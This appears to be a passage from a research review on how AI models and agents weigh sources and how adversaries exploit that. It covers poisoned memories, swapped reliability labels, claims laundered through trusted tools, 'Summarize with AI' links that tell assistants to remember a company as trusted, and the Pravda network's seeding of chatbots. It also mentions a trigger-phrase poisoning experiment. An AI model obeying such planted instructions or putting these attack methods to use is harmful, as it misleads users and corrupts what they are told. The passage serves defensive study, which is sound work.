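They then inserted false claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed the model only one report from each detected group. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. The method can't detect sources that agree on a lie and write it up separately, as the pages in SearchGEO's synthetic consensus appeared to do.

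### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

Models sometimes trust a source even when they can recognize what is wrong with it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the rest and supported its estimate with a research method and statistics. Some of the statistics were impossible. One 95% confidence interval from a sample of 2,400 was 0.06 percentage points wide, when it should have been about 3.5.

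The models identified the error at least 95% of the time when the researchers showed them this claim alone and asked for a statistical review. In the chat, impossible statistics still gave the source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the interval looked suspicious but still relied on the source.

Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. The scores below measure reliance on the dissenting source, where 0 means that the model followed the other sources and 1 that it followed the dissenter:

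| | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

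The researchers conclude that the prompts produced blanket scepticism instead of discernment. These figures suggest some discernment, because the gap between reliance on valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. GPT-5.4 became much less willing to rely on impossible statistics and hardly less willing to rely on valid ones. But the two larger Claude models also became considerably less willing to rely on valid statistics, and a real defender would seldom know in advance which errors to list in the prompt.

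In other tasks, too, models can identify bad information in a separate check and still use it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports that on logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when checking them separately. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that research agents, which search and write reports over many steps, could adopt false conclusions from documents that models consistently identified as misleading in a separate check.

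In *DRNOISE* (2026), one ordinary-looking false document reduced accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points among models that otherwise did well on the tasks. The agents had often found the true records too, but they used the document that stated an answer directly. An adversary may therefore be able to mislead such agents without first building trust.

### Models with an explicit track record

Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models a record of each source's past accuracy, which web pages usually lack. Two sources contradicted each other, and one had been right in seven of eight earlier reports while the other had been right in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the records, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the models' choices changed.

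| | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

With α and β set to 1, the track-record formula gives the better source's report a weight of ln(8/2), or 1.39, and the other's a weight of zero, so the better source has an 80% probability of being right. An ideal agent, which always chose the likelier answer, would score 100 in the last column, and one that chose each answer in proportion to its probability of being true would score 60. GPT-6 Sol behaved like the ideal agent, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source but made almost no use of that information when choosing an answer.

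A model that ignored track records would be protected from forged ones but would lose the benefit of genuine ones. In this test, an adversary who could swap the records would determine all of GPT-6 Sol's answers. All the records were genuine, so the experiment did not measure whether a model would notice a forgery.

Zhang and colleagues also tried different prompts on three Qwen models that made little use of the records. Restating the facts about each source just before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to about 65 points in both. The effect stayed below 1 point in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B with every prompt.

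### Reliability labels

Some fact-checking systems condense a source's reputation into a label such as HIGH or LOW trust. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of altering these labels. For 1,584 claims, they swapped the HIGH and LOW labels, kept the evidence and source names the same, and compared a model's output before and after. The model had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and state its confidence and whether to search further.

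Su and colleagues argue that labels should affect confidence and the decision to search, but not the verdict. Confidence and searching each changed in the right direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But swapping the labels also changed 4–23% of confident verdicts in the Qwen3 models and 16–50% in Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model.

Not all these changes are errors. If a source becomes less reliable, its report should have less weight, and the remaining evidence may well be insufficient. Most of the changed verdicts switched to or from "insufficient". Su and colleagues accept that a designer might allow such switches, so they count complete reversals separately. Reversals made up 13–40% of the changes in their main test.

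Even a reversal can be reasonable when labels change the balance between sources. In one of the researchers' examples, the claim was that people had not practised social distancing at John Lewis's funeral. Raising the label of a Facebook post that contradicted the claim switched the verdict from "supports" to "refutes", which was correct. Reversals are harder to defend when every source has the same label and all the labels change together.

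Training can strengthen a model's dependence on labels. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve two Qwen3 models at fact-checking. The rewards made no reference to the labels, yet in the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, the share of confident verdicts that changed after a label swap rose from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main test. This training changes how the model treats every labeled source it later sees, while a page planted in a single search affects only that search.

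In the training data, every claim that came with a LOW source happened to be false, so a model could earn rewards by relying on the label. An adversary able to add training examples might create such a pattern on purpose. This pattern can't fully explain the result, however, because the increase came from verdicts of "insufficient", while reversals became rarer.

To reduce this effect, the researchers trained the models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. In the smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters, the training made changes of verdict caused by the labels 7–35% less frequent in four of six settings. In the main test, these changes fell from 8.9% to 7.8% of confident verdicts, with no loss of accuracy and no clear loss of the useful effects on confidence and searching. The benefit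 carried over to a test without any labels.

The retraining did not reduce complete reversals. In the larger model, ordinary training had raised the overall rate of changed verdicts by 4.5 percentage points, and the retraining lowered it by only about 0.4 points, which could be chance.

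## Experiments on AI agents with memory and on groups of agents

The models in SearchGEO kept no memory between questions, but many AI agents now save notes and look them up in later sessions. An adversary that gets one falsehood into an agent's notes can mislead the agent each time it looks them up.

An agent's notes may contain facts, such as which database a project uses, as well as how confident the agent is in a fact or how much it trusts a source. A stored false fact, like a false reliability estimate, can do harm each time the agent relies on it. In the earlier example, overrating a source that guesses at random did more harm than one believed lie after six questions. If the agent stores the lie and relies on it ten times, overrating the source does as much harm only after 50 questions. A false estimate still affects what the agent believes on more subjects, and an adversary can plant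 one as an ordinary note, as companies have tried to do with commercial assistants.

The next two memory experiments assign a trust value to the channel each fact came from, such as a web page or the user. The designers set these values in advance, and the agent never revises them. The experiments therefore test how well fixed trust values protect an agent's stored beliefs, but not whether an adversary can corrupt trust the agent has learned.

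### Trust inferred from wording

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tests Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. For a report with reliability r about a fact with n possible values, Nous sets the probability that the source would make that report at r if the reported value is correct, and at (1 − r)/(n − 1) if some other value is correct.

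Singh found that this belief updating helps only when reports have different reliability values. On a standard set of questions about long conversations, a memory that kept only the newest value did about as well as belief updating, probably because the conversations rarely contained contradictory reports of differing quality. In a simulation with many contradictions, Nous predicted the current value 67% of the time when it treated every report as equally reliable, and 100% of the time when it was given each report's reliability. Keeping the newest value scored about 74% in both cases.

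Reports rarely come with reliability values, so Singh had a language model infer them from the wording. It gave lower values to statements with phrases such as "I think" and higher values to those with words such as "confirmed". Nous answered correctly in all four kinds of scenario where confident statements tended to be true, while a language model that read every statement in order scored 90%. In a fifth kind, Singh made the true statements hesitant and the false ones confident, and Nous got every answer wrong.

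An adversary can word false claims to sound authoritative. When Singh did this, the claims received an average reliability score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hesitant versions. Singh designed both the claims and the scoring system, so the result shows that such a score is easy to manipulate, but not that any defence in use would fail.

### A ceiling for each channel

Singh's remedy is to use whichever is lower, the value inferred from the wording or a value assigned to the channel. Confident wording then can't raise a claim from a web page above the ceiling for web pages. In the test, four trusted reports established a belief, and an attacker sent up to 50 false ones through a channel with a ceiling of 0.2. This table gives the share of 400 trials in which the false value won:

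| Memory | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Infers trust from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses the lower of wording and channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The update formula explains the last row. If the fact has two possible values, a report from a channel with a trust of 0.2 has a weight of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. Nous therefore counts each false report as evidence for the truth, and many such reports only strengthen the correct belief. The protection holds against any number of reports up to a channel trust of 0.5, where each report has zero weight. Singh found that it fails above about 0.55. At 0.55 each report weighs 0.20, so 50 of them outweigh four reports at a trust of 0.9.

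Counting a channel's reports in reverse misleads the agent when those reports are true. If the four trusted reports have a reliability of 0.9, an adversary could outweigh them and turn the agent against the truth by sending seven true reports through the 0.2 channel. Singh measured a similar effect by sending genuine corrections through a channel with a ceiling of 0.3. Accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios.

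The protection also depends on how many values the fact can have. With ten possible values, a report with an estimated reliability of 0.2 still counts in favour of the value it claims, because the report is more likely if that value is correct than if any other single value is. By the same formula, 22 false reports would then overcome the four trusted ones. Giving every untrusted report a weight of zero would avoid both problems, but the agent would then learn nothing from that channel.

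Singh's test assumes that every channel has the right label. An attacker can get around the labels by laundering a claim, which means passing it through an intermediary the agent trusts, such as a software tool that has read the attacker's data. The attack succeeds 100% of the time if the claim takes on the tool's high rating, but the success rate returns to 0% if the claim keeps the low rating of its original source. To preserve the original rating, an agent would need to track where each piece of information came from through every tool it uses, and Singh did not build a system that does this.

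### Losing the truth along with the lies

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured how many questions an agent could still answer correctly, rather than the share of attacks that succeed, which doesn't show how much true information a defence discards. The memory system was Aegis, which Karunanidhi's own company develops. Each of the 120 questions came with about 250 rounds of conversation that contained the answer.

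For each question, a language model wrote, in a single attempt, three short exchanges that asserted a false answer. One false answer was that the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the correct number was 20. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the stored memories and reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%. Aegis retrieved 15 memories per question, and a false one always ranked first because its wording closely resembled the question.

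Aegis screens the content of each memory before storing it, but it rejected none of the 360. In a separate test, the same kind of screening caught 83% of hidden instructions while flagging 3.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. The claim about the playlists contains no instruction, and only the number is wrong. Karunanidhi argues that no screener can generally detect such a falsehood from the text alone, which seems right. A screener could detect that the claim contradicts an earlier memory, but it would still have to determine which one is correct.

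Aegis also considers provenance when it ranks memories. It multiplies a memory's similarity to the question by one weight, w, and its trust value by another, v, and adds the results to a few smaller terms. Ordinary conversation had a trust value of 0.7 and the false memories had zero. A false memory therefore outranks a true one if its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7v / w.

With the default weights of v = 0.15 and w = 0.60, this threshold is 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32, so the default setting did almost nothing. Karunanidhi then raised v to 0.35 and lowered w to 0.45, which moved the threshold to 0.544, and tried different mixtures of trusted and untrusted memories:

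| Contents of the memory | Accuracy without provenance | Default weights | Stronger provenance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories untrusted, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Some harmless memories also untrusted | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true answers untrusted | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The 70% in the second row overstates the benefit, because the stronger weight also removed untrusted memories that had nothing to do with the answer. In the last row, the stronger weight prevented Aegis from retrieving the right memory for any of the 120 questions. The model usually said it didn't know, which is safer than giving a false answer but makes the memory nearly useless. An adversary could slander a good source and cause the same loss without any false reports, just by getting the source labeled as untrusted.

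With the stronger weight, false memories still made up 8.8% of what Aegis retrieved in the first mixture, down from 20%. Aegis excluded every true answer from an untrusted channel, but it retrieved some lies because the attacker had worded them to match the questions.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this kind of formula can both resist an attacker and keep useful untrusted content. The experiment tested only two settings, so this conclusion is partly an extrapolation. A threshold slightly above 0.32 might have lost fewer true answers, but it would have been easier for an attacker to overcome by improving the wording, which this attacker never tried.

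The proposed alternative is a quota that limits how many retrieved memories can be untrusted but reserves some places for them. Nobody has tested it on Aegis, and it may not work well there. Without any defence, false memories took three of the 15 places, so a quota of three would change nothing. Under a smaller quota, false memories could still displace true answers from untrusted channels.

Labels may also be wrong in the first place. Karunanidhi describes a 2026 proof by Yedidel Louck that defences based on content or on a recorded chain of origins can't withstand laundering, in which an attacker gets the agent itself to summarize a false claim, gets a trusted tool to repeat it, or manufactures corroboration. Louck's solution permanently records the origin of each memory when the agent first writes it and requires corroboration before giving the memory more authority.

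### How one model rates another

In a group of agents, each agent is a source for the others, and they may exchange many messages without learning who was right. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how a language model's trust in another agent changes in this situation. They asked GPT-5.6-luna for its opinion on a question, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. They then showed it another agent's earlier statements and asked it to estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that this agent's judgment was sound. They asked for the estimate again after showing it a new statement that strongly agreed or disagreed with its opinion.

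This measures trust directly, since the model rates the other agent instead of following or rejecting its advice. In 86% of 712 measurements, the rating moved in the predicted direction, rising after agreement and falling after disagreement. The sizes of the changes had a correlation of 0.85 with those predicted by the researchers' theory, after the researchers fitted one overall scale.

The theory closely resembles Olsson's equations for belief-based learning. It predicts that an agent loses more of a model's trust by contradicting a firm opinion than a tentative one. If the model assigns an 84% probability to the other agent being sound, contradicting an opinion the model holds with 98% confidence should lower its trust about ten times as much, on the researchers' scale, as contradicting one it holds with 62% confidence. An adversary could therefore gain trust by agreeing with the model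 at first, then use that trust to influence it on subjects where it is unsure. The experiment did not test this strategy.

The researchers tested only one model, on questions of opinion whose answers nobody could check. Agreement may be reasonable evidence of good judgment if the model's own opinions are usually sound. The ratings also don't show whether the model would rely on the agent in a different task.

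In a second experiment, the researchers fixed another agent's track record and measured its effect on the model's conclusions. The questions were about invented historical records, and the other agent had been right on 0, 4, 10, 16 or 20 of its last 20 answers. The model's conclusion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements. In two-fifths of the measurements, the other agent had been right at most four times, so the model must usually have treated such an agent as more likely to be wrong than right and moved away from its answer. Some models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment made almost no use of track records, but a model that responds to them this way could be misled by a forged one.

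Simulated groups of simple learning programs that used the theoretical rule did polarize. In eight simulations, 400 agents began with random opinions and random trust in one another. After each agent had heard from every other about 500 times, they had split into two camps that trusted their own members and distrusted the other side. In other simulations, many agents overestimated how much they agreed with members of their own group. If this bias was strong and common enough, trust followed the group labels, even though the labels were arbitrary.

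Caticha and colleagues haven't tested whether groups of language models polarize in the same way. The single model they measured followed the rule only approximately, and real agents might not exchange hundreds of messages with every other agent. The experiments therefore support the claim that agreement leads to trust in one language model, but the evidence that trust leads to polarization comes from the simulations.

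### Agents that refuse at first

An agent may also give in to an adversary without coming to trust it. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated 150 agents trying to reach destinations in New York and 100 adversaries trying to steer them past billboards. All ran on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and none knew which others were adversaries. The researchers trained both sides over ten rounds of the simulation.

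The agents initially rejected more than 90% of harmful suggestions, but at least 70.7% of the agents visited a billboard in every round. In an analysis of 1,500 journeys, the researchers classified 84.6% of the agents that had first refused a harmful suggestion as eventually manipulated. A safety test that measured only the first refusal would have missed most of these failures.

The 84.6% figure measures behaviour, and it could arise without any change in trust. Suppose an agent rejects each harmful suggestion with 90% probability and its trust never changes. After 18 suggestions, there is still an 85% chance that it has accepted at least one. The figure also includes every visit to a billboard, even if the agent might have gone there anyway.

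Journeys with one adversarial contact led to a billboard 56.6% of the time, compared with 94.8% for journeys with several. Repeated persuasion may have weakened the agents' resistance, but this comparison can't isolate its effect because an agent that gets lost and travels for longer also meets more adversaries and passes more billboards. Three other language models judged how far agents had been manipulated and agreed only slightly, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

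To find out whether an agent's trust in an adversary has changed, researchers could ask the agent to rate the adversary before and after their conversations, as Caticha and colleagues did. They could also have the adversary give advice on an unrelated matter and see whether the agent follows it.

Training made the agents more willing to follow honest advice, and they still rejected most harmful suggestions. The share of agents that reached their destinations rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, but the round with the most successful journeys was not the one with the fewest billboard visits.

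### Errors small enough to keep trust

An adversary can also stay trusted by keeping its lies small. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) studies a central dispatcher that assigns passengers to robot taxis based on the taxis' reported positions. A hostile taxi claims to be beside a waiting passenger, receives the job and never arrives. To avoid detection, it also limits the distance between its reported and true positions, a tactic the researchers call monitor-aware spoofing.

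The simulations used records of taxi demand in San Francisco and usually had 35 honest robots. When the dispatcher didn't monitor the robots, a single hostile one could make the costs of delays and cancellations keep rising. With monitoring, each robot had a trust score for its reported position. Hostile robots that told smaller lies kept scores closer to those of honest robots but still disrupted the service.

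Here trust is an explicit number that determines whether the dispatcher keeps using a robot. The link between small lies and high trust is an assumption of the simulation. The average score falls in proportion to the size of the lie, so a false position that is off by 10% of the longest trip across the network moves the average a tenth of the way from the honest level to the hostile one. Real data from GPS attacks determined only those two levels. Running the simulation showed that such small lies can still attract enough jobs to cause serious disruption.

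The dispatcher kept a second score based on outcomes. It rose with successful pickups and fell when requests expired or a robot failed to complete a job it should have completed. Learning from outcomes was slower than checking positions, but it caught robots whose reported positions looked normal. Combining the two scores left the fewest hostile robots in service.

The second score can still tolerate a lot of cheating. It starts at 0.5 and equals

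(1 + 0.25g) / (2 + 0.25(g + b)),

where g is the number of successful pickups and b is the number of penalties. The dispatcher removes a robot for bad outcomes only if the score falls to 0.1. A robot that never picks anyone up therefore needs at least 32 penalties. A robot that makes one pickup for every nine penalties never falls that low, so it could stay in service indefinitely if its position score remained acceptable. This is the con-man's strategy with far fewer good acts. Francos and colleagues tested only hostile robots that never provided good service, and they leave such mixed strategies to future work.

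### Auditing changes in belief

A trust score alone doesn't show why an agent accepted a claim. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents keep an explicit record of each belief, the evidence for it and the reliability of its sources. Before an agent stores a new belief or acts on it, the system would trace the evidence to its origins and check whether apparently independent reports share one. It would also check whether a series of small changes has moved the belief further than the evidence justifies. It could then accept the change, reduce it, hold it for verification or reject it.

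Such records would let an agent rescore its sources once it discovered that a belief was wrong. The proposal also limits how far a single report can move a belief. The largest permitted change is

ηQ(1 − u)(1 − p),

where Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, p measures signs of manipulation such as urgency, and η sets the overall scale. The role of uncertainty here seems questionable. The less certain an agent is, the less this formula allows it to learn, whereas under Bayes' rule a report usually moves an uncertain agent more than a confident one.

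Li and colleagues built a prototype and ran several tests. Some simulations only illustrate the idea, because they assume how beliefs respond to an attack. In a test of deceptive requests involving images, the prototype reduced the share of unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2%, but this measured whether it could filter responses, not whether it could protect trust. In 400 attacks on an agent's tools and memory, it reduced the rate at which the agent chose a harmful tool from 6.5% to zero, but a simple list of approved tools did equally well.

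A test with four rounds of messages gives better evidence. The attacker repeated claims from a common origin or gradually changed the meaning of what a trusted source had said. The researchers counted how many unsafe beliefs the agent stored, and how many legitimate changes each defence wrongly blocked:

| Defence | Unsafe beliefs stored, out of 240 attacks | Legitimate changes blocked, out of 219 |
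|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier based on provenance | 20 | 10 |
| Auditing without checks for shared origins and accumulated changes | 74 | 0 |
| Full auditing | 0 | 0 |

Without the checks for shared origins and accumulated changes, auditing was no better in this test than having no defence. The researchers removed both checks together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. They had also built the attacks around the patterns that the checks look for, so a different attack might succeed more often. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is much older than the models now in use.

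None of these tests included forged provenance or a corrupted registry of sources. Either could make reports with the same origin appear independent, and the audit would then record the wrong reason for the agent's change in belief.

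## Manipulation observed in deployed systems

In those experiments, the attackers were researchers who knew exactly what they had planted and could run the same agent without it. People who investigate attacks on deployed systems rarely have either advantage. They have to infer how an attack affected anyone's trust from traces such as a link, a citation or an unexplained delay.

### Links that tell an assistant whom to trust

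Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that some of these prompts also include instructions unrelated to the summary. One prompt was to summarize an article and to remember its publisher, an education company, as a trusted source for citations. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

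A company can use two ordinary features to try to get an assistant to treat it as a trusted source. A link to most major assistants can carry a prompt, which the assistant runs as though the user had typed it, and many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. The company can therefore put a prompt in a link that instructs the assistant to remember the company as trusted. If the assistant obeys, the entry in its memory looks like a preference the user expressed. This raises the assistant's estimate of the company's reliability without the company building or forging a track record. Capping how much the system trusts each channel wouldn't help unless the system could distinguish text the user typed from text a link supplied.

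Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

Free tools make such buttons easy to add. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* promises that each share "creates a lasting impression that influences future AI responses". This sales claim is good evidence that the companies want to influence later responses, but poor evidence that they succeed.

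Microsoft's figures count attempts and don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether a saved note later changed a recommendation. Microsoft adds that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. But email is only one place where such links appear, so the number of companies using them is probably well above 31.

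*AI Recommendation Poisoning*, a follow-up by the security company Reflectiz, describes buttons that were live on commercial sites. A seller of consent-management software used a button to tell assistants, without asking the visitor's consent, to tag its blog as a source of expertise. A web security vendor put "ask AI" buttons on the pages where it compared itself with competitors. It used a hidden prompt to tell the assistant to base its summary solely on the vendor's own page and to save the vendor's domain as a trusted source for future security questions. A buyer who wanted a neutral second opinion would have received the vendor's opinion instead, and the saved entry could have influenced the assistant's answers months later.

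Reflectiz states that the effect lasts indefinitely, but it supports this with sample exchanges rather than measurements, and it sells software that detects such links. Someone could easily test the claim by opening two new accounts, clicking the button in one, and asking both the same purchasing questions over the following weeks.

### From a trusted site to its comments

Trust planted in this way might also benefit people who did not plant it. Many of the sites Microsoft found have comment sections or forums where anyone can post. If an assistant remembers a site's address as trusted, it may trust everything at that address, including comments that contain false claims or malicious instructions.

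Suppose an assistant would normally treat an anonymous comment as no better than a guess, but a planted note raises its estimate of the whole site's reliability to 90%. One comment there recommending a fraudulent investment can then raise the assistant's belief that the investment is sound from 50% to 90%. The fraudster doesn't have to pay for promotion because the company has already promoted the site. Microsoft presents this as a risk and reports no case in which it happened. An assistant could avoid it by recording trust in authors instead of sites, but it would then need to know who wrote each piece of text.

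The links are easy to expose because the prompt has to be readable for the assistant to follow it. Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted", "future" or "cite". This search would catch all the examples above, but a company could avoid it by rewording its prompt. Users can also look through what their assistant has saved and delete entries they don't recognize, though an entry may not show that it came from a button they clicked weeks earlier.

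### The Pravda network

The Pravda network has tried to reach AI systems through the open web. It is a group of sites that look like independent news outlets but republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The French government agency Viginum traced its administration to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network began in April 2022 and published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. Several research groups have concluded that the network publishes for machines, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

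For *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested whether chatbots repeat false claims spread by the Pravda network. Analysts asked ten chatbots about 15 of these claims, using three prompts for each: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written as if by someone who wanted to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six responses, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles that spread the claims.

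The 34% figure overstates the risk to ordinary users. A third of the prompts came from would-be propagandists, and some of those included instructions for bypassing the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard also counted a response as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, four times each in each of two countries. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these did so to support the claim.

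Some researchers think chatbots cite false stories because of data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little. For example, NewsGuard asked chatbots why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Truth Social had never been available in Ukraine, so few reporters had reason to write about a ban there, and a chatbot that searched for one would find mostly sites that had invented or copied the story.

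The pattern of citations fits this explanation:

| Type of question | Responses | Cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely covered claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources | 160 | 20 |

The table also shows that the two audits' results are closer than their headlines suggest. When the other audit used NewsGuard's questions, 9% of responses cited a Pravda site, close to the 12% in NewsGuard's audit. The results differ much more on how often chatbots repeated a claim, which depends heavily on the prompts and the scoring.

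Citing a Pravda site and repeating a falsehood were also separate problems. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, while Gemini produced about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims and never cited a Pravda site. An audit that counted only links would therefore rank Gemini among the safest of the four chatbots.

### Whether seeding and data voids are rival explanations

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the grooming had worked, Pravda sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. That is a fair test of the claim that the network has distorted chatbots' answers about Ukraine in general, and the results contradict the claim. But the test can't separate deliberate seeding from data voids. Flooding the web with millions of articles will have the most influence on subjects nobody else covers, so both explanations predict the same results. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge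 that a campaign could exploit voids, but they doubt that Pravda does so on purpose, because it translates everything regardless of whether Western media cover it. Yet a network that copies everything will fill some voids without looking for them.

A void also lets a source influence a chatbot that doesn't trust it much. Suppose a chatbot gives an obscure site a reliability of only 0.6. If ten better sources contradict the site, its report makes almost no difference. If nobody contradicts it, the chatbot gives the claim a 60% probability, and if it must answer yes or no, it will say yes. If five such sites carry the same article and the chatbot mistakes them for independent sources, the probability rises to 88%. The network may therefore get its claims repeated through the same kind of synthetic consensus that worked in the tests with planted pages, even while its reputation stays poor.

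Some of the claims are also falsely attributed to reputable outlets. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) describes a fabricated video, with the logo of the French magazine Le Point, about 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly deserted while receiving medical treatment in France. Claude confirmed the story and cited a Pravda site. It apparently never searched Le Point's website, which had no such report.

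### What would settle the dispute

The most direct way to test whether the network succeeds is to remove its pages from a chatbot's search results and see whether the chatbot's answers change. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) includes a small test of this kind on Claude. Blocking 191 sites cut the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 out of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claims hardly differed, at 10 and 13 out of 34.

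This might mean that the blocked sites had contributed nothing, or that the chatbot found the same claims elsewhere. NewsGuard had predicted the second outcome, because the network copies most of its material from sources that would remain available. But 34 pairs of answers are too few to tell, since detecting a fall from 30% to 20% would take roughly 290 answers in each condition.

If the articles enter a model's training data, blocking the sites during a search won't help. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training, held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if a single monthly crawl had contained all of them, they would have made up only about one page in 50,000. Their share is much higher on narrow topics, where they could influence a model more.

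DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, tested what Llama 3.1 405B had memorized by giving it the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so archiving doesn't guarantee that a model will memorize the text.

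DFRLab couldn't run the test on most Pravda articles because they appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. It still expects them to skew future models, and cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a large model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That is a much simpler change than altering which claims a model presents as true. A model can also reproduce an article without presenting its claims as true. A better test would ask a newer model, with web search switched off, about false claims that only the Pravda network had published and invented claims that nobody had published.

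None of these tests would show whether the Pravda network has raised chatbots' trust in its own sites. To test this, researchers could show a model the same report under a Pravda address and under an address it has never seen. If the model believed the Pravda version more, the network's years of publishing would have increased its trust in those sites. If it believed that version less, negative coverage of the network would have outweighed the volume of its articles.

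### Newer audits

Marchl and colleagues report that the Pravda network had grown to 6.3 million articles a year by 2025. In April 2026 they tested the free version of Claude for NewsGuard and found that it repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to typical users, citing RT or a Pravda site each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in 4% of answers to similar prompts. At that rate, three or more such answers out of 20 would occur by chance about one time in 23, so the increase could be real. But the 20 prompts came in pairs about the same ten claims, which makes a chance cluster of bad answers more likely.

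GDI deliberately asked about data voids, choosing topics that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the answers ranged from "there is no evidence" to a plain yes.

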